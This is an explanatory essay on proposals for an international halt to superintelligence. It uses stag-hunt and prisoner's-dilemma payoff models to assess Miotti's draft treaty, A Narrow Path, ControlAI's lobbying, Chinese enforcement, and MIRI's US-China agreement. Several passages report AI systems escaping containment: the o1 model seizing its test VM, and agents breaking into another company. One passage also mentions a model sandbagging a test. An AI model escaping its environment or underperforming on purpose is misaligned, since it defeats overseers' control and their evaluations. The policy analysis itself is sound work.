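# Plans for an International Halt to Superintelligence, and Whether States Would Join Them

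## Prisoner's dilemma and assurance game: two ways to describe an AI race

Since 2023, advocacy groups and research institutes have published several plans for an international halt to superintelligence, in which states agree to stop advancing the most capable AI systems and let each other check that they have stopped. The plans differ on who goes first and how far the restrictions reach, but they all depend on whether a state that knew its rival had stopped would stop too or race ahead to win. Readers who expect the state to stop will see a halt mostly as a matter of inspection and trust, while those who expect it to race on will consider inspection nearly useless, because it would only confirm to the state that its rival was no longer competing.

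Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at human level across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A halt is an agreed stop to advancing general AI capabilities, with existing systems still in use. Under a verified slowdown, development continues at a limited, monitored pace.

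### Four outcomes and two ways to rank them

Take two states, each of which can restrain itself or race. Game theorists label the four possible results, from one state's point of view, with four letters:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | R (both restrain) | S (the state is cheated) |
| **State races** | T (the state races alone) | P (both race) |

In a prisoner's dilemma the order is T > R > P > S. Racing is better for a state whether its rival shows restraint (T beats R) or races (P beats S), so knowing what the rival will do doesn't change the state's choice. Both states therefore race and end up with P, although both would have preferred R.

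An assurance game has the order R > T ≥ P > S. The decisive difference from the prisoner's dilemma is that R is greater than T, so a state would rather join a halt than win against a rival that has stopped. Racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, both states restraining or both racing, which neither state can improve on by changing course alone. Both prefer mutual restraint, but they can get stuck racing because each fears being the only one to stop. This can happen even if neither wants victory, as long as each suspects the other of racing or suspects that the other suspects it of racing.

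So the sight of two governments racing is weak evidence about which game they are in, since both games can produce a race. What separates them is the comparison of T with R. A government that believes it would control a superintelligence, and that control would bring lasting dominance, may well put T first. If it thinks that whoever builds ASI first will probably lose control of it, R looks better. (Formal models of the AI race try to put numbers on this.)

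### How confident a state has to be

In an assurance game the right choice depends on how likely the rival is to comply. Call that probability c. A state that restrains gets, on average, cR + (1 − c)S. A state that races gets cT + (1 − c)P. Restraint is at least as good when

c(R − T) ≥ (1 − c)(P − S),

and solving for c gives the required confidence, the lowest probability of compliance at which restraint is the best choice:

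c* = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

P − S is what a state loses by holding back while its rival races. R − T is what it loses by racing against a rival that has held back. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, both differences are 1 and the required confidence is 50%. If being cheated is much worse, with S = −2 and everything else unchanged, P − S rises to 4 and the required confidence rises to 4/5, or 80%. The state values mutual restraint as much as before, but it needs far more assurance that its rival will hold back before it does so itself.

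In the figures below, R stays at 4 and P at 2, while the payoffs for being cheated and for racing alone vary.

| | S = 1 | S = −2 | S = −7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T = 2** | 33% | 67% | 82% |
| **T = 3** | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| **T = 3.5** | 67% | 89% | 95% |

As T rises toward R, the confidence a state needs that its rival will cooperate rises toward 100%. Once T exceeds R, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of confidence is enough. The change between the two games is gradual. At T = 3.9 and S = −2, a state would need to be about 98% sure that its rival will cooperate, which in practice may be as hard to achieve as changing the state's preferences.

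Fear of the race itself has the opposite effect. If governments come to believe that a two-sided race is nearly as bad as being cheated, P falls toward S and they need less assurance. With R = 4, T = 3 and S = 1, lowering P from 2 to 1.2 cuts the required confidence from 50% to 17%. Nobody has measured these payoffs for any real government, so the formula is more useful for showing which changes help than for setting a target.

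### From the stag hunt to the security dilemma

The assurance game goes back to a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), in which hunters can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, but one of them sees a hare he could chase instead. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished this game from the prisoner's dilemma in a 1967 article about how much a society saves for its descendants. In the prisoner's dilemma, each person prefers not to save whatever the others do, so people save only if compelled. In the assurance game, each person would gladly save if sure that the others would, so assurance is enough.

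Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied the stag hunt to international politics. Catching the stag together stands for cooperation and disarmament, which every state ranks first. Each state ranks being armed while others are disarmed second, a general arms race third, and being disarmed while others are armed last (R > T > P > S). Jervis also described how suspicion reinforces itself. A hunter who voices doubts about the others makes them expect him to leave, which gives them a reason to leave first.

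Jervis used the term "security dilemma" to mean that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. He thought the fear of exploitation, the S payoff, was its strongest driver. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to take the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. But a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does before it responds. Jervis's example was the American argument over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to withstand a Soviet lead. Supporters held that "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." People who argue about an AI halt often disagree about S in the same way, over whether a state that discovered cheating could still catch up or would already have lost.

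Jervis found a more mundane mistake in a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The writer considered what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia built one, and if both did, and concluded that building was better on balance. He never mentioned the case in which neither built. People who apply the argument "if we don't build it, they will" to AI make the same omission. They compare S with P and T but leave out R, the payoff when neither side builds.

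Jervis thought states differed from the hunters in the stag hunt. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so a rival that sincerely supports a halt today may drop it after a change of government. States also try to control resources beyond their borders to secure supplies, even when they would prefer to leave things as they are. And if mutual defection (P) becomes the worst outcome while defecting alone (T) is still the best, the game turns into Chicken. Each side then tries to convince the other that it will not back down, in the hope that the other will. This complicates efforts to bring about a halt by persuading governments that the race is deadly, because if only one side is persuaded, the other may leave it to hold back alone.

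Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, distinguish three sources of fear, which call for different remedies. Mistrust is uncertainty about what an adversary wants or can do, misperception is imperfect information about what it does, and misunderstanding is uncertainty about its beliefs, including its beliefs about oneself. Monitoring data centres would mostly reduce misperception. It would do less to reassure a government that doesn't know whether its rival would honour a halt next year, or whether its rival trusts it.

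### Can states reassure each other?

A government may know that it would keep to a halt but not know whether its rival ranks T above R. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled this situation in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). He found that trustworthy states can reassure one another with costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for cooperation. His historical case was Mikhail Gorbachev's attempt to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

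*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested a two-round version of Kydd's model in the laboratory. In its basic payoffs, a benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from exploiting the other player, 0 from mutual defection and −1 from being exploited, so its required confidence that the other will cooperate is 50%. A hostile player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting the other player, with the same payoffs otherwise. Each player knows only its own type, and "trust" is the probability it assigns to the other being benign.

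The players first meet over small stakes and then over large ones. If the opening stakes are tiny, a hostile player will cooperate at first to set up a bigger gain later, so cooperating doesn't show that a player is benign. If they are too large, even a benign player will not risk cooperating. In a range between the two, benign players cooperate and hostile ones do not, so a cooperative move shows that a player is benign. Kydd showed that such a range exists however low trust is at the start. It exists because both types lose equally from being exploited, but only the hostile type gives up a gain by cooperating.

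This result is encouraging for halt plans, with two reservations. First, the model has another equilibrium, at any level of trust, in which everyone defects in both rounds. Kydd set it aside as unrealistic. Second, laboratory players cooperated less than the model predicts. Intermediate stakes worked best, as Kydd expected, but even then many pairs of benign players ended up competing, and low initial trust reduced cooperation more than predicted. Laboratory players are not heads of government, so I would not assume the shortfall would be the same size in diplomacy, but it is a reason not to assume that two states willing to cooperate will manage to do so.

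The method also requires a first step that risks little. States could halt in stages, for instance by declaring their chips before they stop any training. This would be harder late in a race, when even the first concession may decide the outcome.

### What each game requires of an agreement

In an assurance game, states need information about each other that they can trust. In principle they need no penalties, because a state that is sure its rival will show restraint would be worse off cheating. Jervis treated inspection as central for this reason, but noted that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee what the other side will want later.

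In a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement also has to change the payoffs. Suppose T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. Perfect information would not lead either state to restrain, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. But if the other parties can impose a penalty worth 2 on a state that races alone, T falls to 2, below R. The states are then in an assurance game, where each must be at least 50% confident that the other will restrain. Side payments can have the same effect. Benefits worth 2 to each state, provided only while both restrain, raise R to 5, and the required confidence is again 50%. In both cases the states still need assurance, and a penalty deters cheating only if someone can detect it.

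Repetition can also help. Jervis pointed out that a prisoner's dilemma repeated indefinitely resembles a stag hunt, because a state that cheats today gives up cooperation tomorrow. With the same numbers, suppose one act of cheating ends cooperation for good. The cheater gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, while a state that keeps the agreement gets 3 every round, so a state does at least as well by keeping it if the chance of a further round is at least one half. Jervis recommended splitting large bargains into series of small ones, so that no single betrayal does much harm. An AI race may differ from ordinary arms control because, if the first state to build ASI gains a permanent advantage or loses control of what it has built, there may be no further round in which to punish it.

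### The family of plans

Most of the plans restrict computation, which is used both for training, which creates or improves a model, and for inference, which runs a finished one. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number used in training measures its scale. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found that most set a threshold in training FLOP. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and chips are easier to track than ideas because they are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain. Researchers disagree on whether a threshold should also count computation used after the main training run, including inference.

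An early example is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), a draft treaty written at the AI company Conjecture. States would prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24. For comparison, the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10^25. States would also prohibit AGI and ASI outright. The ban above 10^24 covers possession and use as well as development, so it goes further than a halt that leaves existing systems running. The parties would review the thresholds every year, since better algorithms let developers do more with less computation. A future international agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that the agency could build such systems safely.

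In 2024 Miotti and three co-authors followed with *A Narrow Path*, which the advocacy group ControlAI promotes. In 2025 the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, published the essay *Keep the Future Human*. It argues against building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and in favor of powerful but controllable AI tools. It also proposes limits on computation and stricter legal liability. The same year, Scholefield and her co-authors proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which a network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also published a draft agreement that year for a halt led by the United States and China. Other plans of this kind include *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is built around a verified slowdown, and the "hardwired pause",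 which relies on controls in the chips.

Whether Miotti's draft would work can depend heavily on which game describes the race. Most of its provisions supply information: states report where their large concentrations of advanced chips are, negotiate access for independent evaluators, set up a hotline and protect whistleblowers. The closest thing to a side payment is a promise to work in good faith toward sharing the benefits of safe AI. States report suspected violations to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China both hold vetoes, and the draft sets no penalty of its own. These terms might be enough for two governments that already preferred a halt to winning the race, but a government that preferred winning would face much the same temptation to keep racing after signing as before.

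## A Narrow Path: national bans first, then a treaty

Miotti's 2023 draft gave governments little reason to stop if they preferred to win the race. *A Narrow Path*, published in October 2024, adds sanctions for states that cheat and benefits for states that join, and it puts national laws before any treaty. By then Miotti was running ControlAI, a non-profit he had founded.

A Narrow Path assumes that superintelligence could cause human extinction and proposes a response in three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries pass laws and set up regulators that should keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, Stability, they create international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states and secret development by governments or private groups. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists learn to measure intelligence and to build powerful AI that people can control.

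In the Future of Life Institute's October 2024 interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti called the 20 years a "forcing function" because a definite number let him and his co-authors check whether their measures would together hold for that long. He expected ASI within 3 to 15 years if nobody intervened, and he thought governments would need most of two decades to build the institutions and the science. He expected AI to keep advancing in the meantime, and thought that at current rates most labour would be automated even without superintelligence. Phase 0 is therefore looser than a halt, since companies could keep improving general-purpose systems under licence as long as they avoided the prohibited capabilities.

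### Four prohibitions

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief that campaigners can take to any government, condenses Phase 0 into four prohibitions and three licences. The prohibitions apply to AI systems of every size and cover superintelligence, AI that improves other AI, systems that can escape their environment, and "unbounded" systems, meaning those for which the developer has no robust argument that the system will not use dangerous capabilities.

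Miotti considers the ban on AI improving AI a precondition for the rest, because a system that can build its own successor could outgrow any limit its developers had set. To limit the ban's scope, *A Narrow Path* coined the term "found systems" for AI that developers grow through mathematical optimisation instead of writing it by hand, such as today's large language models. Under the ban, no found system may improve another. Miotti's example of a clear violation was GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5. People could still improve AI themselves, a chip company could use AI to design chips, and a laboratory could use AI to transcribe its meetings. Courts would decide unclear cases.

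This prohibition drew the earliest criticism. starship006 (2024), a blogger more sympathetic to the other conditions, thought the set as a whole costly and the measures needed to meet it unpopular. ControlAI answered such complaints by saying that the definition of found systems excludes most software. That is true of software in general, but a critic pointed out that ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI product of the day is a found system. Miotti himself said in 2024 that Anthropic and OpenAI were already using their current models to speed up the engineers who build the next ones. So the ban would affect daily work at the companies it concerns most, and they would have strong reasons to argue over how much help counts as "considerable".

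The rule against escape follows similar logic, since restrictions on a system are useless if it can leave the place where they apply. Miotti's example came from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model in September 2024. The testers had given the model a computer security exercise that, because of a fault, could not be solved as intended. The model gained control of the virtual machine that hosted the exercise, started a fresh copy of the exercise and solved it there. It never left the server, and people disagree on whether this was a breakout, which is why Miotti wants outside inspectors to decide such cases and companies to carry the burden of proof. His September 2026 article, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, describes a less debatable case, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of containment that summer and into another company. ControlAI's brief also lets the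 regulator forbid access to outside systems, even when the developer has authorised it, if the regulator finds the scope unsafe. AI agents are useful largely because they can act on outside systems, so their usefulness would depend heavily on how a regulator used that power.

The requirement that systems be bounded comes from ordinary engineering. A bridge builder can calculate in advance how many cars the bridge will carry, but AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, sometimes a year after release. Narrow systems can meet the requirement easily. A program that reads cancer scans and cannot run code, for example, will not hack anything. Miotti thinks developers could also bound general systems in principle, for instance by showing that a model's training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not derived any from other material. Nobody had done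 this for a fully general system when he spoke, and he doubted that it would work for a true superintelligence. Until someone does, a regulator would have to either refuse most frontier models or accept weak arguments that they are bounded.

Nobody can yet say exactly which systems a ban on superintelligence would cover, because there is no accepted scale of general intelligence. Miotti proposed that governments instead test AI systems on jobs that remote workers do, and treat any system that outperformed the workers as if it had crossed the computing threshold for a licence. This would catch a model that had become very capable through better algorithms, even if the computing power used to train it was below the threshold.

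### Licences and limits on computation

Under ControlAI's brief, a developer needs a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and must submit plans for managing its risks, including how to shut it down. Others who build products on a licensed model need an application licence, which they get automatically if the product doesn't make the model much more capable. Cloud providers and data centres that operate above 10^17 FLOP per second need a compute licence, and must track their hardware and know who their customers are.

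Together, the two numbers give a rough breakout time, the period a cheater needs to build what the rules forbid. An unlicensed data centre running nonstop just below 10^17 FLOP per second would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to perform 10^25 FLOP. Miotti described the same idea for larger facilities. States would cap each data centre's computing power so that inspectors could work out in advance how long an illegal training run would take and how many extra chips the operator would have to smuggle in.

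Ten unlicensed data centres working together could finish the training run in under four months if they lost no time exchanging data. Miotti replied that training across distant sites is inefficient, and that international monitoring and sanctions would have to deal with any that still took place. The threshold is also so low that the regulator would have to license many operators that have nothing to do with frontier AI. About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, are enough to exceed 10^17 FLOP per second at the precision commonly used in training.

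Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by giving it more computation when it runs, which a training threshold doesn't measure. Miotti accepted that this "challenges" limits on computation, but not that it defeats them, and pointed to the prohibitions and the remote-worker test as further safeguards. As computation limits become less effective, the plan depends more on these less precise rules.

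The regulator could withdraw licences, delete AI systems and pursue offenders under criminal law. The full plan would also let it stop training runs and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. ControlAI's American version of *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* gives these duties to an independent AI Security Institute outside the Department of Commerce. Commissioners from both parties would run the institute, and fees from the companies it regulates could pay for it.

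### What a state would get for joining

Phase 1 proposes two international bodies because national laws apply only within a country's borders. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that a country that restricts its own developers while others rush ahead will start to ask why it is limiting itself.

One body that A Narrow Path proposes is an International AI Safety Commission, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civilian nuclear material. The commission would monitor stocks of computing power, check that each country enforces the safety conditions, and help countries monitor each other. Inspectors could begin with large data centres, which are already visible because they use a lot of electricity and their chips come from a few suppliers. Later, the chips might confirm that a training run has a valid licence.

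The other is GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, a joint laboratory modelled on the European physics centre CERN. Under military-grade security, GUARD would do more advanced work than private companies would be allowed to do, and would share the results with member states once it had shown them to be safe. This would give governments a legitimate way to pursue ambitions they might otherwise pursue alone. The interviewer asked why a country such as Nigeria should join if its economy might grow faster outside. Miotti answered that Nigeria would get GUARD's discoveries and protection from a danger that would reach the country wherever it arose. He also admitted that much of the research could be used to make weapons, so GUARD might release some of it only to member governments and some of it to nobody.

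A country with no frontier developers would gain from joining GUARD, because it would receive technology it could not have built. The United States and China would have to share work they might otherwise do alone and give up any lead they had. The two states whose membership matters most would therefore benefit least from it. GUARD could still appeal to either of them if it feared it was losing the race, and to both if they feared the race more than they wanted to win it.

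Phase 2 is more a research programme than a set of rules. Miotti compared the study of intelligence to the study of heat before thermometers, when people could only say that one pot of water felt warmer than another. With a proper measure of intelligence, developers could predict a system's abilities before building it and stop at a safe distance from superintelligence. He wants this research to lead to transformative AI that remains a tool, and the plan does not depend on humanity ever building superintelligence.

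### A race that everybody loses

*A Narrow Path* has no payoff table, but Miotti was explicit about the payoffs. "Everybody loses if we do," he said of developing superintelligence now, adding that it would not be "the victory of one nation" over another. If he is right, the result is equally bad whether one state races or both do, so T, P and S are equal and only R, mutual restraint, is good. With R set at 4 and the other three at 0, the required confidence is zero. A government that believed this would lose nothing by stopping first, whatever its rival did, except the commercial and military gains it might have had from AI short of superintelligence. On this assumption, it makes good sense to put national bans before the treaty.

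Passing a national ban before there is a treaty makes much less sense to a government that thinks it has a fair chance of controlling what it builds. Such a government may still prefer a joint halt to winning, but if being cheated would harm it badly, it needs a lot of assurance about its rival before it stops. Under Phase 0, it would have to pass its laws before any international inspector had examined anything on the rival's side.

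Miotti had a second argument for governments that still hope to win. He told the Future of Life Institute that "the alternative to cooperation is war", because other nuclear powers would not let one country take over. This argument makes winning less attractive whether or not ASI can be controlled. But it works only if rivals notice in time and are willing to fight, and a government confident of its secrecy or speed might doubt both. Miotti also said that if cooperation fails, one country will have to force the others to stop, so states should try cooperation before the "war route". The plan provides sanctions for states that join and then cheat.

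By 2026 Miotti was putting more weight on pressure. In his September article he answered the question "what about China?" by calling on the United States and its allies to "prevent and deter" the development of superintelligence anywhere in the world, starting with bilateral agreements. So he no longer expects the shared danger alone to persuade states to stop, if he ever did. The plan treats the race as an assurance game, or something even easier to resolve, but keeps pressure in reserve in case it is a prisoner's dilemma.

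### Lobbying country by country

ControlAI turned the plan into a campaign with *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which has two steps. The first is to draft policies against superintelligence and the developments that lead to it. The second is to inform every relevant person in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants, journalists and civil society groups, and persuade them to take a public position. Countries would adopt the measures "domestically first" and then build pressure for a treaty. No particular country has to go first, and anybody can join in by writing to their own representatives.

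In a pilot in the United Kingdom, ControlAI won public support from more than 20 parliamentarians in less than three months, over a third of those it had briefed. By December 2025 the number had passed 100, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. ControlAI (2026) reported in March that it had briefed 279 lawmakers in all and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. It also reported that its work had led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* reports that more than 30 Canadian MPs and senators have backed ControlAI's call for their government to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence.

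These lawmakers did not all endorse the same position. The first British statement recognised the risk and asked for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes this as a deliberate choice to raise awareness first and argue for a prohibition later.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel brought the prohibition to Parliament on 8 September 2026 by introducing the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI had drafted it, as Out-Law News reported in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill defines superintelligence as AI able to leave state authorities helpless, gives the government new powers to monitor and restrict possible precursors, and requires it to seek a global treaty, according to Mynet's Turkish-language report *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket”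 uyarısı geldi*. ControlAI also advised on a US bill to ban superintelligence, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced that month.

A week after Sobel introduced his bill, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Private members' bills like Sobel's rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, and Mynet judged the American bill unlikely to pass too. Miotti (2026) nevertheless urged governments to act at once, without waiting for another warning shot, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

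This is fast work for a small organisation. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an outside assessment, compared its recruitment of parliamentarians with eight other British campaigns and rated further funding among the most cost-effective options for people who take extinction from superintelligence seriously. But recruitment is an early measure of progress. The House of Commons alone has 650 members, most of the supporters hold no government office, and no government had adopted the ban as of mid-September 2026. After Sobel introduced the bill, Miotti told reporters that a law in one country leaves the possibility that someone builds superintelligence elsewhere, and that only agreements between countries can deal with that.

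The method is also limited because it depends on elected representatives whom citizens can contact and who can embarrass their own government. In July, Fortune (2026) listed Germany, Canada and the United States as the countries outside Britain where ControlAI was active.

### How the plan might fare in China

Apart Research, a group that organises research hackathons, held a policy sprint with ControlAI in which participants looked for weaknesses in *A Narrow Path*. One participant, who had lived in China, studied how Phase 0 would work there. The study draws on how China regulates other industries, so it provides no direct evidence about AI, but its analogies are specific enough to be useful.

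*A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". The study's author argues that regulators in China face pressure from the central government, local governments and favoured companies at once. Attempts to set up an independent electricity regulator in the early 2000s met this pressure, and AI rules already depend on enforcement campaigns that follow the priorities of the state and the Communist Party. A regulator might at first overlook an under-reported training run or a test on which a model had deliberately done badly, and eventually miss a real attempt at superintelligence.

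The proposed fix is to require national regulators to be competent and open to inspection, rather than independent. China's civil nuclear industry works roughly this way, since the IAEA inspects it alongside Chinese agencies that answer to Party-led ministries. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which facilities to offer for inspection, while a ban on superintelligence would need access to places the government might prefer to keep closed.

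Even a determined central government has to work through local officials, whose careers depend on growth and investment. Between 2013 and 2017, officials in the smoggy Chinese provinces of Hebei and Shandong protected their factories from a national clean-air plan by under-reporting emissions and switching off monitors. Local governments could likewise shield an AI company that brought them money and prestige. Central inspections offer a remedy, since compliance with the clean-air plan improved once Beijing bypassed the local authorities and sent its own teams. The author suggests that a treaty could supply equipment and training to local bodies, which would place international observers on site without accusing anyone. Stronger central control might also help, but it conflicts with having an independent regulator and makes enforcement depend on Beijing's continued support.

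The companies themselves might evade the thresholds. In one scenario, a laboratory trains several models below the limit, partly on grey-market chips, and then merges them into a more capable one while its internal review boards approve the paperwork. A laboratory anywhere could try this, but the author thinks it more likely in China, where competition is fierce and internal oversight weak, and cites the retailer Pinduoduo, whose apps exploited flaws in Android to collect users' data. Chinese models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 have also nearly matched larger Western ones with much less training computation, so even honest developers may approach dangerous capabilities without reaching a limit. The suggested countermeasures include chips that log snapshots of a model during training, so that inspectors can compare the snapshots with the developer's account. These would need the cooperation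 of Chinese chipmakers and data centres, which the Party committees inside technology companies might help to secure.

The plan assumes that the Chinese government wants the treaty to work. The author expects that to be the hardest part, and thinks the plan addresses it too late because it doesn't deal with defection by states until Phase 1. The author argues that a country dependent on foreign chips has a reason to comply, since it has much to lose from sanctions. As its own chip factories improve, the threat weakens and the temptation to race grows.

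The study presents this as a qualitative payoff grid that contrasts a chip-dependent country with a self-sufficient one. It avoids a formal model because its author thinks researchers already treat states too much as interchangeable units. Put into the notation used earlier, the argument looks like this, with illustrative numbers and with R at 4, P at 2 and S at 1 throughout:

| Country's position | T, racing alone | Required confidence |
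|---|---|---|
| Depends on imported chips, fears sanctions | 3 | 50% |
| Makes most of its own chips | 3.5 | 67% |
| Self-sufficient, sanctions hardly matter | 4.5 | No confidence is enough |

When chip sanctions lose their force, a government moves from an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, even if its fear of superintelligence hasn't changed. A treaty that relies on these sanctions therefore weakens over time, and export controls that push China to build its own chip industry may speed this up.

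To counter the trend, *A Narrow Path* proposes offering incentives from the start. China could have a senior role in GUARD, access to markets and to advanced chips with built-in controls, and the use of safety-tested models that non-parties don't get. Members could also promise in advance to share the profits if one of them develops safe and very lucrative AGI. That promise would keep its value longer than access to foreign chips, which is worth little to a country that makes its own.

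The author thinks the United States and its leading AI companies may currently be a larger obstacle than China, whose centralised government could enforce a ban firmly once it decided on one. Treating China as unwilling before talks begin could also make it unwilling, much as Jervis's suspicious hunter gives the others a reason to leave. In the study's terms, the United States is already the self-sufficient country. This slightly overstates its independence, since it relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines for its best chips. But Taiwan and the Netherlands are friendly, and nobody can threaten the United States with the kind of sanctions that might hold China to a treaty.

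## The MIRI agreement: a halt led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI, a research non-profit in California, sets out fifteen draft articles for a halt led by the United States and China, with a commentary on each. These two countries have the least to gain from the rewards in *A Narrow Path*, a plan that any country with a willing parliament can start. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until developers know how to build superintelligence safely, which they think may take decades. They put little hope in countries that stop alone, because they estimate that a pause by the United States would gain only about six months.

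An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The two texts share most of their rules but differ on who is in charge. The first created an International Superintelligence Agency, whose council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, decided most matters by majority vote. In the November version, the Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can admit others later. Both must agree to every decision, and either can veto proposals from the agreement's staff, the Coalition Technical Body.

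### A council of two

The United States and China do most of the world's frontier AI development, so an agreement without either would achieve little. Scher and colleagues also think a small council can change the rules faster as the technology changes. Neither government would trust an international agency to check on the other, so each uses its own intelligence services to verify compliance, and the Technical Body gives both governments everything it learns.

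The smaller council makes inspections easier to block. Any party may ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of a suspected site, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council decides by consensus, and the draft doesn't require a member to abstain when it is the suspect. The United States or China could therefore veto a search on its own territory, whereas under the earlier treaty a majority of the council could have ordered one. Finding that a party has broken the agreement also requires consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself. The council would have real power over smaller states, but between the United States and China it would mostly supply information, and each would have to decide for itself what a refused inspection meant.

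Taiwan poses a separate problem because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it already does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without being a party.

### What developers could still train

The parties would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the limit in Miotti's 2023 draft. Unlike that draft, the agreement would let people keep using larger models that already exist. Developers had trained between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them, so a ban on their use would be unenforceable. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of finished models should keep developers from turning old models into much better ones.

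Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need permission. The developer submits its code, data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing before it starts, wherever in the world it takes place. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, partly because an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of forbidden research. The Technical Body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities look worrying. It can also authorise exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, even for runs above 10^24 FLOP, which are otherwise banned. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval.

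Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so their proposed agreement limits training computation instead and sets a low threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the agreement would prohibit its developer from training it again. Their precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships.

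The safety margin shrinks as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that these improvements cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a developer could do with 10^24 FLOP what had previously taken 2.7 × 10^25. For this reason, the agreement also restricts research.

### Sixteen chips

Inspectors can enforce a training limit only if they know where the chips are. Under the agreement, any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be kept at a declared site that is open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect universities but few hobbyists. MIRI's *Summary* compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

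The limit of 16 H100s follows from the training thresholds. Running efficiently, that many chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years, so an owner could do modest work unobserved but would find a forbidden run impractical. A lower limit would be safer if inspectors could enforce it, but Scher and colleagues expect finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult.

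Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres would stay where they are, while smaller clusters would move into larger facilities and their owners would use them remotely. Scher and colleagues want the chips together because today's chips aren't secure enough to monitor from a distance, and better security features might take two to five years to develop. If an owner broke the agreement, other states could also disable a few large sites more easily than many small ones.

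Some other plans track only new chips, which should soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues object that the old chips could still be enough for a secret project, even as a small share of the world's total. They also reject voluntary registration because each power would assume that the other was hiding chips. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

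An appendix sets out how governments would find the chips, starting with the largest clusters.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time needed to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

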